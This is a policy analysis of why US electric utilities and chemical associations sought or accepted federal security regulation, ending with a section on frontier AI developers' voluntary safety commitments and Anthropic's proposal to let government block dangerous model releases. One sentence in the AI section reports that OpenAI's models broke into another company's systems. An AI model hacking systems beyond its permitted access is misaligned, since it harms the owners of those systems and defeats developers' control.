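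A wish to control the rules explains NERC's request better than the ACC's. NERC already wrote the grid's rules but could not enforce them, and some proposals would have given the job to FERC. Section 215 gave NERC the power to enforce its rules and secured its role in writing them. The ACC already controlled its own code, and before Section 550 DHS had no authority to review security at most ACC members' plants. If the ACC wanted only control, it had good reason to oppose any federal law, unless it believed Congress would pass one anyway.

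## Whether the industries chose regulation or yielded to it

The ACC fought a federal chemical security bill in 2001 and 2002, but by March 2003 it was urging Congress to pass one. NERC started asking for a law in the late 1990s, several years before the blackout that moved Congress to act. These dates help to separate the explanations. A company that expects a law whatever it does has good reason to support a mild one, even if it would rather have none. If an industry asks for a law that nobody is about to impose, free riding or a real fear of disaster explains the request better.

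### How the power industry avoided a law in the 1960s

The blackout of November 1965 cut off power to 30 million people, yet it led to only one bill in that Congress, on regulating the largest transmission lines. After a second big failure, in the mid-Atlantic states, the next Congress had nine bills to consider. Carver (1969), in *Electric Power Reliability*, doubted that there would have been a determined drive for a law without a second failure so soon after the first. Carver sat on the Federal Power Commission, which produced its own draft bill in June 1967, according to the record of a U.S. Senate hearing.

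Congress never passed that bill, but according to NERC's timeline it "stimulated the development of an industry reliability council". By Carver's account, utilities in the blacked-out areas also committed hundreds of millions of dollars to improvements, and utilities elsewhere committed similar sums.

In March 1969 Robert Gerdes, president of the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, told a House committee that customers had electricity 99.98% of the time, or all but about an hour and three-quarters a year. He asked how best to deal with the remaining outages. Eight reliability bills were before Congress that year, but the industry kept its voluntary system. The threat of legislation had helped to create that system, which then probably made legislation seem less necessary.

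### Why NERC asked for a law in the 1990s

Two large outages hit the West in July and August 1996. On October 28, NERC's chairman, Richard Grossi, cited them in a letter titled "A Call to Action" and hinted that the voluntary arrangement would have to change. On January 6, 1997, the board voted unanimously to require NERC's regional councils to comply with its policies, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Frontlines* (1997). Until then, the councils had only been expected to make their "best efforts" to comply. The board said peer pressure would not be enough, but it still had no legal power to punish anyone.

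Meanwhile, the Energy Secretary's panel on reliability began work that January. In its interim report in July, the panel advised Congress to clarify FERC's authority over a self-regulating industry body. NERC's own panel of outside experts reached a similar conclusion in December. By July 1998, as First and Faugust describe, NERC was merging several drafts of a law into one, with help from the companies and the Department of Energy. Its board approved the result on February 1, 1999, and the Clinton administration largely adopted it.

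This sequence could mean that NERC was yielding to regulation. Since 1991, its president had been trying to keep FERC from taking over reliability, and the 1996 outages gave Congress a new reason to consider such a takeover. If NERC expected a law anyway, writing the bill was the best way to keep its role.

However, Congress did not act for years, and NERC kept asking. The Senate passed NERC's bill in 2000, but it died in the House. Oil & Gas Journal's *NERC's plan to set electric grid standards raises questions* reported that the chances of passing it as a separate law were fading, and that the new chairman of FERC was not enthusiastic. Cook still urged the Senate in June 2001 to pass the bill that session, when an organization that only wanted to avoid regulation could have let the matter drop. NERC's persistence is hard to explain as yielding to regulation, but it fits either a wish to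 stop free riders or a wish to secure its own authority.

Mandatory standards had long had wide support in Congress, but they were delayed because lawmakers kept attaching them to large energy bills that failed over other provisions, according to The Electricity Forum's *Energy Bill Would Let Electric Industry Set Rules for Grid*. Some buyers and sellers of power preferred this because they feared that passing the reliability rules first would weaken support for the other measures they wanted. Even after the blackout of August 2003, which caused about $10 billion in losses, Senate leaders insisted on passing the whole package. Senator Maria Cantwell complained in 2004 that people were "holding this reliability bill hostage", as The Electricity Forum reported.

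The 2003 blackout explains why Congress passed the law but not why NERC wanted it. Section 215 repeats almost word for word the language that NERC's board approved in 1999, so NERC does not seem to have changed its request much in response to the blackout.

The 1996 outages are more likely to have changed NERC's position, since Grossi wrote less than three months after the second one. But the 1965 blackout was bigger, and the industry had responded to it by setting up a voluntary body. The main difference between the two periods was competition. NERC's communications director told Public Utilities Fortnightly that NERC's reforms went back to a 1993 report, which had led it to consider opening its regional councils to independent generators and power traders. A FERC proposal in 1995 sped up the process, and the outages sped it up further. On this account, the outages exposed a weakness that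 competition had already created. This supports the free-rider explanation, although it comes from NERC's own spokesman.

### The ACC's campaign against the Corzine bill

Senator Jon Corzine of New Jersey introduced the Chemical Security Act on October 31, 2001, seven weeks after the September 11 attacks. It would have put the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in charge of security at chemical plants, with fines of up to $25,000 a day for each violation. It would also have required companies to consider safer chemicals and processes.

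The ACC's president, Fred Webber, opposed the bill at a Senate hearing in November. In *Statement of Frederick L. Webber*, he argued that existing laws already promoted security and listed more than a dozen, including laws on flammable fabrics and child-resistant packaging, which do not address terrorism. He asked Congress to pay to finish a Justice Department study of plants' vulnerabilities before doing anything else, and to protect companies from disclosure and antitrust laws when they shared security information.

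Some of Webber's objections were reasonable. Parts of the bill applied to the owner or operator of any "chemical source", which Webber said would include anyone driving a car. The bill also seemed to make a company responsible for a release that terrorists had caused. Webber said this would make it "a crime to be a victim of a crime". But Webber did not offer Congress an alternative law that would bind chemical plants.

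In June 2002 the ACC's board adopted its security code, and on July 25 a Senate committee approved a revised version of Corzine's bill by 19 votes to 0. The bill had less support than the vote suggested: Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma voted for it on the understanding that its sponsors would negotiate with Republicans before going further, according to *Chemical Reaction* (Wexler and Benton, 2003), a report from the campaign group Common Cause.

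The ACC then led more than two dozen trade associations in a campaign against the bill. They wrote to senators and bought advertisements, arguing that voluntary measures would work better than mandatory ones. In a letter quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *EPA security plan for refining, chemical plants blasted* (2002), the coalition said that the EPA lacked security expertise and that the bill would disrupt work already under way. The Edison Electric Institute signed the coalition's letter, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Chemical Security Heats Up* (2002). The institute also belonged to the coalition behind NERC's bill, so the utilities supported one binding rule while opposing another, and did not favor federal regulation in general.

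The EPA was meanwhile considering its own security rule, which it could have issued under the Clean Air Act without a vote in Congress. On October 2, 2002, EPA administrator Christine Todd Whitman confirmed that the government had dropped the idea. She said the administration would instead support a future bill from Inhofe that put the Department of Homeland Security in charge. Congress created the department that November, but did not include Corzine's bill in the law.

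| Date | What the ACC said | What was happening in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| November 2001 | Opposed Corzine's bill and asked for a study first | Corzine had just introduced the bill |
| August–September 2002 | Said voluntary measures would work better than the bill | A committee had approved the bill, and the EPA was considering its own rule |
| November 20, 2002 | Looked forward to working with the next Congress on security legislation | The EPA had dropped its rule, and Corzine's bill had failed |
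| March 20, 2003 | Urged Congress to pass a national program | Republican leaders were drafting a bill that put DHS in charge |
| March 2005 | Asked for national standards, with DHS inspection and enforcement | Inhofe's bill had stalled in the previous Congress |
| December 19, 2005 | Complained of "extraneous environmental provisions" | Senators had introduced a new bill |

### When the ACC changed its position

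The November 2002 statement, a press release from the American Chemistry Council (ACC, 2002), praised Baltimore's new security ordinance but did not ask for a law. By March 20, 2003, the ACC was asking Congress for a law to make sure that plants assessed their vulnerabilities and fixed the problems they found, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Chemical industry endorses government plant security reports* (2003). Bulk Transporter's *ACC backs chemical security legislation* (2005) quotes the ACC on its "longstanding support" for federal legislation, which was then about two years old.

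From the start, the association wanted to turn its own code into law and opposed any role for the EPA in security, according to EHS Today's *Terrorism Fears Fuel Support for Chemical Plant Security Law*. It still opposed Corzine's bill because of the provisions on safer processes. An aide to Corzine claimed that companies did not want to submit their assessments to the government at all, though the Republican drafts would have let DHS inspect plants.

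The ACC could reasonably hope that Congress would base a law on its security code, because there was a precedent. The association created an emergency planning program in 1985, after the Bhopal disaster, and Webber told the Senate that the 1986 federal emergency planning law was largely derived from it.

The timing suggests that the ACC was not simply giving in. In the late summer of 2002, when Corzine's bill had a unanimous committee vote behind it and the EPA was preparing to act alone, the ACC fought both and won. By March 2003 the strict law had become less likely, because Republicans controlled the Senate and Corzine's reintroduced bill, nearly identical to the old one according to the Congressional Record (2003), had no Republicans among its ten co-sponsors.

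But a law of some kind had become more likely. Whitman and Tom Ridge, the head of homeland security, had expressed support for legislation, and so had some Republican senators, according to Government Executive's *Senator reintroduces chemical plant security bill* (2003). Paul Orum, who led a group campaigning for public access to information about chemical hazards, predicted to EHS Today that a bill would pass that year and said, "The only question is whether it's a sham or not." The ACC gave its support after the administration offered to back a bill that met the ACC's main demands.

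A company might support a mild law even if it thought a strict one would probably fail. Suppose, using invented figures, that the mild law would cost it $10 million and the strict one $40 million, and that passing the mild law would rule out the strict one. If the mild law fails, Congress may pass the strict one later or do nothing. The company should support the mild law if it thinks the strict one would otherwise have more than a 25% chance of passing, because a 25% chance of losing $40 million has the same expected cost as losing $10 million for certain. Suppose also that either law would benefit the company by $6 million, because careless competitors would have to improve. The net costs fall to $4 million and $34 million, and a 12% chance of the strict law is enough.

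A company can therefore partly choose a law and partly yield to it. The ACC had reason to think the danger might return. Three candidates for the Democratic presidential nomination, John Edwards, John Kerry and Joseph Lieberman, signed on to Corzine's bill in March 2003. The EPA still believed that the Clean Air Act could be read to cover plant security and had held back for fear of lawsuits, so a new administration could have tried again.

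The threat explains the ACC's later conduct less well. Inhofe's bill stalled in late 2003, and a spokesman for his committee called the chance of a Senate vote "pretty slim" in EHS Today's *Congress Stalled on Chemical Plant Security Bill*. The ACC asked for a federal law again in 2005, though by then state laws had given it another reason to want one. When senators introduced a new bill that December, ACC president Jack Gerard protested that four years was "simply too long to wait", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *American Chemistry Council Addresses Proposed Security Legislation* (2005), although the ACC had spent part of that time defeating the first bill. Gerard also accused some members of Congress of "playing politics" by demanding environmental provisions, in Bulk Transporter's *ACC president chides Congress for security planning* (2005). The ACC would rather wait longer for a law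 than accept those provisions.

### Whether the attacks changed the companies' minds

A less cynical reading is that the companies learned from the September 11 attacks. The attacks can explain why the ACC took security more seriously but not, by themselves, why it changed its position on legislation between September 2002 and March 2003. Webber told senators that after the attacks "our estimations of the probability of a worst-case scenario have changed", and there is little reason to doubt this. The association's security experts had been working on guidelines for a year before the attacks, and they revised them before publication. But the ACC first responded by improving its voluntary measures, and it was still fighting a binding law a year later.

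The free-rider problem was also already known. Wexler and Benton recount that during the 2002 campaign, environmental groups pointed out that the ACC's code covered only a small fraction of the sites Corzine's bill was meant to protect. So the ACC had good reason to know that most sites were outside its code when it told Congress that voluntary measures would work better. This is the hardest fact to reconcile with the view that free riding was its main motive.

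The members' spending on security may have changed the group's view. The code was only about three months old in September 2002. Over the next year or so, the members assessed their plants and began paying for improvements, and all 140 met the code's December 31, 2003 deadline for securing their highest-priority sites, according to MHL News' *Safety in chemical industry's numbers*. Having already spent that money, they had less to lose from a law. The assessments may also have shown members how weak some plants were, although they covered only the members' own sites.

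The ACC was also shrinking, from 180 members in November 2001 to 140 around the start of 2004 and 128 in mid-2005. Mergers or changes in how it counted could explain the decline, but an association that is losing members while adding to their duties has more reason to want those duties to apply to every company. A simpler possibility is that Greg Lebedev, who became president after Webber retired in late 2002, preferred to negotiate.

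The two industries therefore differ in how far they chose regulation. NERC asked for a law, helped to write it and kept asking when Congress lost interest. The ACC opposed a law until it had defeated the version it most disliked and the government had offered one it preferred. The threat of legislation explains the ACC's change in 2003 well, but it explains the ACC's persistence in 2005 and NERC's campaign less well.

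### Which records could settle the question

Internal papers would show the two bodies' motives better than their testimony does, and some of NERC's are available. First and Faugust cite the agenda for its July 1998 board meeting, which covered the draft law, but NERC had already decided to seek legislation by then. The minutes from October 1996 to January 1997 and the full text of Grossi's letter would be more useful. The free-rider explanation would gain support if the trustees mostly discussed companies that were breaking the rules. If they mostly discussed what FERC or Congress might do to NERC, they were probably trying to protect its position.

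The important period for the ACC is the winter of 2002–2003, but no board minutes from those months appear to be public. If the minutes were mostly about vote counts and Inhofe's draft, that would suggest the board was seeking the best terms it could get. A presentation to the board on members' security assessments, or on plants outside the association, would suggest instead that it had changed its mind about the risk. The Washington Post did obtain internal documents in which senior EPA and Homeland Security staff doubted that the industry could make its plants safe without federal oversight. These documents show that the threat of regulation was real, but not how the ACC responded to it.

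Lobbying records are public but reveal little about motives. Greenpeace, the environmental group, examined more than 600 lobbying reports to trace the industry's lobbying on chemical security in 2006. It counted 215 lobbyists and estimated that businesses had paid them between $16.4 million and $74.5 million, CBS News reported. The range is probably so wide because such reports usually give one total for each client, however many issues the lobbyist worked on. The reports also don't record what a lobbyist asked for. Drafts and letters that passed between the ACC and Inhofe's staff in early 2003 would be much more informative, because they could show which provisions the ACC wanted and which it merely accepted.

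## What splits within the industries and later conduct reveal

Companies in the same industry faced similar threats and politics, so when they disagreed about a law, the differences between them may show who expected to gain from it. Their conduct after the law passed is also evidence, because by then they knew what the rules cost them.

### Three chemical associations at one hearing

When Durbin asked the Senate for a chemical security law in July 2005, two other trade associations testified alongside the ACC. The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association (SOCMA) represented companies that made specialty chemicals in batches to order. The National Petrochemical & Refiners Association (NPRA) represented refiners and virtually all US petrochemical makers.

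SOCMA supported DHS's request for more authority. It asked for stricter requirements at riskier plants, help for small companies to comply, credit for voluntary work, and federal power to override state rules. Matthew Barmasse, who testified for the association, said about 90% of its members were small businesses (*Testimony of Matthew Barmasse*, 2005). SOCMA's support is therefore evidence against the idea that the ACC wanted a law in order to burden smaller rivals, because SOCMA should have objected to such a law.

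Security could be expensive for a small company. Barmasse worked for ISOCHEM, which had 93 employees and sales of about $25 million. Since the 2001 attacks it had spent more than $750,000 on security, including fences, guards, background checks, a siren to warn the community and the closure of a local road. This was about 0.8% of its sales each year, whereas the ACC's members had spent little more than 0.1% of the whole industry's sales. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the ACC's members made only part of those sales and ISOCHEM made phosgene, a gas that armies used as a weapon in the First World War. Even so, it suggests that security cost small companies more relative to their sales, which is an assumption of the theory of raising rivals' costs.

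SOCMA probably supported the law anyway because its members were already paying for security measures. The association required them to follow Responsible Care and its security code, so a law that gave credit for this work would have raised their costs less than those of companies outside the code.

SOCMA's testimony gives less support to the free-rider explanation. Barmasse accepted that some companies might be neglecting security, but said they were mostly small users of chemicals and doubted that terrorists would want to attack them. He added that only 10 to 12% of the roughly 15,000 sites on a federal list of chemical hazards were involved in making chemicals. If the companies outside the codes were neither competitors nor likely targets, SOCMA's members had little to gain from regulating them.

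Barmasse feared that ISOCHEM would have to follow New York and federal programs that were "totally different", and so asked for the federal law to override state law. The usual argument for preemption concerns companies with plants in many states, but ISOCHEM was a single small plant in western New York. Without a federal law, it would have had only New York's rules to follow, so preemption was a condition of its support for a federal law and not a reason to want one.

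The NPRA did not ask for a law. Its president said in *Written Statement of Bob Slaughter* (Slaughter, 2005) that the existing system was working well, but that the association would not oppose reasonable rules. He said the NPRA had drawn up its principles for a law "in response" to the committee's and DHS's support for one. The NPRA was clearly yielding to regulation, whereas the ACC had been asking for a law for more than two years.

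Slaughter also worried that companies would share less information with DHS if it became their regulator. The country had not built a new refinery since 1976, and he did not want an expensive mandate to threaten the existing ones. If Congress did act, he wanted it to copy the maritime security law. Senator Susan Collins, the committee's chairman, asked whether DHS should be able to shut down an insecure plant, as the Coast Guard could. Slaughter accepted that a regulator needed that power as a last resort.

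Collins also asked Durbin whether companies that paid for security were losing out to competitors that didn't. Durbin said this was "certainly a consideration" and that members wanted a level playing field, but that their main aim was to protect an essential part of the country's infrastructure. Slaughter later replied that the competitive concerns "run both ways", because owners with less capital might have to close plants if the law made every company match what the largest in the world had chosen to spend. He did not accuse the ACC of wanting this, and he thought requirements based on each plant's risk, the kind the ACC was asking for, would prevent it.

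| | ACC | SOCMA | NPRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Large chemical makers | Specialty chemical makers, mostly small | Refiners and petrochemical makers of all sizes |
| Security code for members | Compulsory | Compulsory, the same code | None |
| Federal security law | Asked for one | Supported DHS's request for authority | Did not ask for one, but would accept reasonable rules |
| State rules | Wanted one national program | Wanted federal law to override them | Wanted federal law to override them |
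| Official control of chemical processes | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| Main concern about cost | Paying again for work already done | Uniform rules that did not suit small plants | Having to match the largest companies' spending |

The associations disagreed much more about whether Congress should act than about what a law should contain. EHS Today's *At Senate Hearing Chemical Industry Supports Security Rules* described their position on the form of the rules as unified. They were especially close on inherently safer technology. Slaughter had "significant concerns" even about a duty to consider safer processes, because officials who reviewed a company's reasons might dictate its choice. In July 2006, after a House committee added a requirement for safer technology to its bill, the NPRA and the ACC both criticized the committee's changes, according to Bulk Transporter's *NPRA, Chemistry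 Council take issue with House security action*.

Whether an association already made its members follow a security code predicts its support for a law better than the size of its members does. Companies that followed a code had less to lose from a law and more reason to resent others that did nothing, so this pattern fits the free-rider explanation. Size does not explain the split, since the association of mostly small companies supported a law and the association that included the big oil refiners did not ask for one.

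But the refiners don't fit that explanation well. Most of their plants already had to meet the Coast Guard's requirements, and the owners could have asked Congress to impose the same costs on competitors inland. The NPRA may have chosen not to ask because it also represented the inland plants.

The three positions are also not independent evidence. The ACC and the NPRA each represented most of the large producers in overlapping fields, so many companies must have paid dues both to an association that demanded a law and to one that didn't.

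### Private, city-owned and cooperative utilities

The electricity industry was less divided. Investor-owned utilities, city-owned utilities and rural cooperatives all joined the coalition behind NERC's bill. Most of the city-owned utilities and cooperatives had been outside FERC's jurisdiction, so by backing the bill they were accepting federal penalties for the first time.

If the big private utilities had designed the bill to burden smaller ones, the smaller ones would probably have fought it. The free-rider explanation predicts the coalition better, because utilities of every size were exposed to one another's mistakes. The preemption explanation predicts very little here, because the bill left most state powers alone.

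The coalition also fits the view that utilities wanted to control the rules. City-owned utilities and cooperatives might have accepted penalties from NERC, where they had a vote, to avoid standards written entirely by FERC. Their support for the bill doesn't show whether they wanted enforcement against rule-breakers or a say in the rules, because the bill offered both.

### The ACC's support for CFATS after 2006

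The ACC kept supporting CFATS once its members had to obey it. In *Statement of Marty Durbin*, Durbin (2008) asked Congress to make the program permanent but leave its substance unchanged until DHS had fully carried it out. He said the ACC had not sought exemptions for its members' plants or anyone else's. He also asked Congress to increase DHS's staff significantly so that it could review security plans and visit every regulated plant. A company hoping for lax enforcement would not normally ask for more inspectors, although a staff shortage could also delay the approvals that companies needed.

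By March 2010 the ACC was calling the program's strong regulatory approach "not only appropriate but necessary", according to Chemical Online's *Industry Asks For Long-Term Regulation Of Chemical Plant Security* (2010). The ACC supported a bill from Collins to extend CFATS.

This support is only weak evidence that the ACC wanted regulation for its own sake. One of the bills before Congress in 2008 would have let DHS override companies' decisions about chemical processes, a kind of government power the ACC had fought since 2001. Keeping the existing program was a good way to avoid a stricter one. An industry that had merely yielded to regulation in 2006 might have said much the same in 2008.

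### The lapse in July 2023

In 2023, by contrast, the alternative to CFATS was no federal program at all. On July 26, a day before the program's authority ran out, Senator Gary Peters of Michigan asked the Senate to pass the House's two-year extension by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. His list of supporters in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023) included Dow, BASF, the ACC, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and associations of chemical distributors, farm suppliers and fertilizer makers. It also included the American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, formerly the NPRA. The refiners had not asked for a law in 2005, but after operating under CFATS they wanted to keep it.

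Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. He argued that companies already had good reason to protect their plants, and that big businesses often like regulation because it keeps new competitors out. He offered to let the extension pass if the Senate attached his bill to check whether new programs duplicated old ones. Peters refused, and the program lapsed.

Paul's argument resembles the theory of raising rivals' costs, but smaller companies wanted the program too. On the day the authority expired, SOCMA (2023) urged the Senate to pass the extension. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that groups representing both large and small companies had lobbied for it. This counts against the idea that big companies were using CFATS to burden small ones, but it doesn't fully answer Paul, who was mainly concerned about companies that had not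 yet entered the business. Established small companies might also welcome a barrier to these newcomers, which had no trade association to represent them.

The lapse ended the plants' obligations as well as the inspections. CISA, the DHS cybersecurity agency that ran the program, suspended the requirements to maintain security plans and report listed chemicals, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). CISA encouraged companies to keep their security measures voluntarily.

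The next day the ACC asked Congress to bring CFATS back. The American Chemistry Council's *ACC Statement Regarding Expiration of Essential Chemical Security Program* (2023) listed three harms: companies would be less able to vet staff, would be more exposed to cyberattacks, and might face a patchwork of federal and state rules. The free-rider explanation would lead us to expect a mention of competitors that might now cut their security spending, but the statement mentioned neither that nor lawsuits.

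The campaign continued after the deadline. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) wrote to every senator in September. In December, after the Senate ended its work for the year without acting, the ACC said it was "beyond disappointed", according to Inside EPA's *Industry Sees Interest In Congress For CFATS Renewal But Hurdles Remain* (2023). More than a year after the lapse, the ACC and the chemical distributors were still pressing for renewal (American Chemistry Council, *ACC, ACD Underscore Value of CFATS Program*, 2024). Representative Laurel Lee of Florida proposed reviving the program through the annual defense bill, according to 3E, a company that advises on chemical regulation.

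None of this had restored the program by September 2026, when GAO reported that it was still discontinued. CISA had also lost most of its chemical security staff, which fell from 214 active employees in fiscal year 2024 to 52 a year later.

### What companies missed most

Company and association representatives told GAO that they most regretted losing the ability to check staff and visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist. Companies can hire guards themselves, but they need the government to search the watchlist. CFATS had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on the list, or roughly one in 38,000. The American Chemistry Council's *Industry Letter Urging Congress to Restore CFATS*, sent to the Senate, cited CISA officials' estimate that about 9,000 new people a month were going unscreened.

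Companies may therefore have supported CFATS partly because it came with a vetting service they could not buy. This motive is not among the five main explanations, and it can't account for much of the original lobbying, because CISA only began the vetting program in 2015. But Slaughter had already asked Congress in 2005 to let companies use government databases for background checks, as financial companies could.

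If vetting were all the companies wanted, a voluntary program would satisfy them. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer one, and noted that the old vetting program had cost only about $500,000 a year. DHS rejected the recommendation in August 2026, noting that it no longer had the legal framework behind CFATS. CISA officials had raised concerns about privacy and unpredictable demand. If DHS had agreed and the ACC had dropped its campaign for CFATS after getting access to the watchlist, that would have shown that the ACC cared much less about binding rules than about vetting.

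The representatives also missed working with CISA officials. They told GAO that they had been able to discuss weaknesses candidly with their contacts there without fear of punishment. Slaughter had feared in 2005 that regulation would end such frankness, but it apparently survived. A company might reasonably see this relationship as free expert advice, though a critic could call it too comfortable.

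### The lapse as a natural experiment

The 2023 lapse was close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for some people or companies much as a researcher would. The industry had not asked for the lapse, and the House had voted almost unanimously against it. It happened because two senators could not agree on a bill about duplicate programs. Plants lost a federal obligation overnight, while states remained free to impose their own.

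The ACC's response is good evidence that it was no longer just yielding to a threat. The main obstacle to renewing CFATS was a senator who thought the program did too much. If the ACC had supported it only to avoid something stricter, it could have let the matter drop, but it was still lobbying for renewal in September 2024.

The response is also hard to explain as a campaign for preemption. Congress had let states set stricter rules than CFATS since 2007, so the program gave companies little protection from state laws. The ACC did fear that states might fill the gap with a patchwork of rules after the program lapsed. But if it had mainly wanted to stop state rules, it would have asked for stronger preemption, and it asked for the old program back.

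The experiment is much weaker evidence of why the ACC wanted a law in 2003. A company that installed gates and fences in 2008 can't recover the money by opposing the rules in 2023. It can save only on continuing expenses such as guards and paperwork, so supporting the rules costs it less than before. Paul made a similar point to Bloomberg Government when he asked whether companies would "run out and tear down their fence". He predicted that nobody would notice the lapse.

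Companies' security spending after the lapse would be a better test of motive. Any that kept paying for guards probably valued security for its own sake, while any that cut back as they lobbied for renewal may have wanted the law mainly to make everyone spend the same amount. But the lapse also ended the inspections that could have shown which they did. CISA told GAO that it had not assessed the effects of ending the program, and GAO found that the old inspection data were no longer reliable enough to use.

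A researcher could still compare plants that CFATS used to regulate with port plants, which the Coast Guard continued to regulate. If security spending fell at the former CFATS plants but not at the port plants, the lapse of CFATS would be the likely cause. Data from the early months might be misleading, though, because companies that expected the rules to return had reason to keep their guards. Congress had extended CFATS four times before, and at the end of 2023 industry representatives still expected chances to renew it.

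### Utilities and direct federal powers over cybersecurity

In 2009, after news reports that Russian and Chinese hackers had infiltrated the electric grid, congressional staff drafted a bill that would let FERC direct utilities' actions and modify their cybersecurity rules itself, which Section 215 did not allow.

At a Senate hearing on the draft that May, the utilities accepted a limited version of the new power. Allen Mosher, speaking for the American Public Power Association, which represents city-owned and other public utilities, recommended giving FERC a narrow authority to issue emergency orders when an attack was imminent, because there would be no time for the usual process. He wanted NERC to keep developing the ordinary standards. David Owens, speaking for the investor-owned utilities in the Edison Electric Institute, also focused on emergencies, according to Electricity Forum's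 *Industry testifies on need for cyber security legislation*. He wanted clear government orders and assurance that they would not seriously harm a utility's operations or equipment.

Joseph McClelland, who ran FERC's reliability office, wanted the commission to have more power. He said it could not protect the grid against cyberattacks because it could not control the content of the standards or keep sensitive information secret. He warned that critical facilities would be "left unprotected" until NERC revised the standards and companies put them into practice.

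The utilities' preference for NERC's process over rules written by FERC suggests that they wanted control as well as protection from free riders, since FERC's penalties would have bound careless companies just as well. But they also had a practical reason. Owens pointed out that every utility runs different equipment in different conditions, so a poorly informed order could itself cause trouble. The utilities were also willing to obey FERC in an emergency, when a mistaken order might do the most damage, which suggests that they were not simply protecting their own authority.

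Public and private utilities took similar positions at the hearing, as they had on NERC's original bill. Mosher also asked for more power to keep security information from the public. Such secrecy could have shielded utilities from criticism, but FERC also wanted better protection for this information.

### Which assets companies called critical

The cybersecurity standards that FERC approved in January 2008 left companies to identify their own critical assets, such as important power plants and control centers. Most of the other requirements applied only to the computer systems those assets depended on. A company that listed no critical assets therefore avoided most of the requirements, which gave companies a financial reason to keep their lists short.

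McClelland told the senators that only 29% of the companies that owned or operated power plants had reported at least one critical asset. He called the problem serious and said it was still unclear what share of the grid's critical assets companies had identified.

The figure does not prove that companies were evading the rules. It counts companies, not plants, so a few large companies could have listed most of the important plants while many small ones correctly listed nothing. And since the grid is meant to survive the loss of any one generator, an engineer could conclude in good faith that no single plant was critical. That reasoning holds when one plant breaks down, but an attacker could disable several at once, and McClelland warned that a coordinated attack could do more damage than the blackout of August 2003.

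If many companies did keep their lists short to save money, that would support NERC's original complaint that some would neglect reliability whenever they could. It would also mean that NERC's request for binding rules was weak evidence of each company's willingness to be bound. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, a company can want a law to make its neighbors more secure and still prefer not to pay for its own security.

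## What frontier AI developers have asked governments to require

The ACC and NERC lobbied on behalf of most of their industries. Frontier AI developers have mostly approached governments separately, and have sometimes taken opposite sides on the same bill. Their requests have changed quickly. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety practices. By November 2026 its chief executive wanted the government to be able to stop a company from training a model.

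### Voluntary codes since 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They agreed to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, and to invest in protecting the weights of unreleased models from hackers and disloyal employees. Weights are the files that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it and can try to remove its safeguards. The chip designer Nvidia joined that September. The commitments set no standard for the protection and carried no penalties.

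The companies also wrote their own safety frameworks. Anthropic published one in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI did the same over the next two years. A typical framework names a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and describes how the company will test for it. If a model has the ability, the company promises to add safeguards. But the company judges its own results and can change the framework. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after its models had broken into another company's systems.

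California gave these documents some legal force in September 2025 by passing SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The largest developers must now publish a framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

The most recent voluntary code is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft was not among them.

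The Accord has one page of text, which calls for four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

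On paper, the third layer is stricter than the ACC's original security code, under which outsiders only confirmed that a plant's physical improvements were in place. But the Accord creates no legal duties, so the government can't fine a company that fails to hire an auditor. Trump called the agreement morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

The text says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

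### Anthropic's requests

Anthropic first focused on transparency. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers of AI would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law might therefore have created pointless work while missing the most serious risks. If companies had to disclose their tests and report incidents, legislators could use the evidence to write better laws later. Anthropic supported SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York in 2025, then SB 315 in Illinois in early 2026. It also asked for a federal transparency standard.

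In June 2026 Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough. His main evidence was one of Anthropic's own models, Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. He compared frontier models to airplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground if they fail its tests, and wanted the government to have similar power to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model.

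Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarizes the legislative proposal that accompanied Amodei's essay. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total arithmetic, and only if the developer has more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A start-up with revenue of $50 million and a research budget of $200 million would be exempt, however large its model.

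Anthropic's proposal covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other three worse. The government could block a dangerous release or deter it with civil penalties, which would depend on the company's worldwide revenue and increase with repeated violations. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that the company's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

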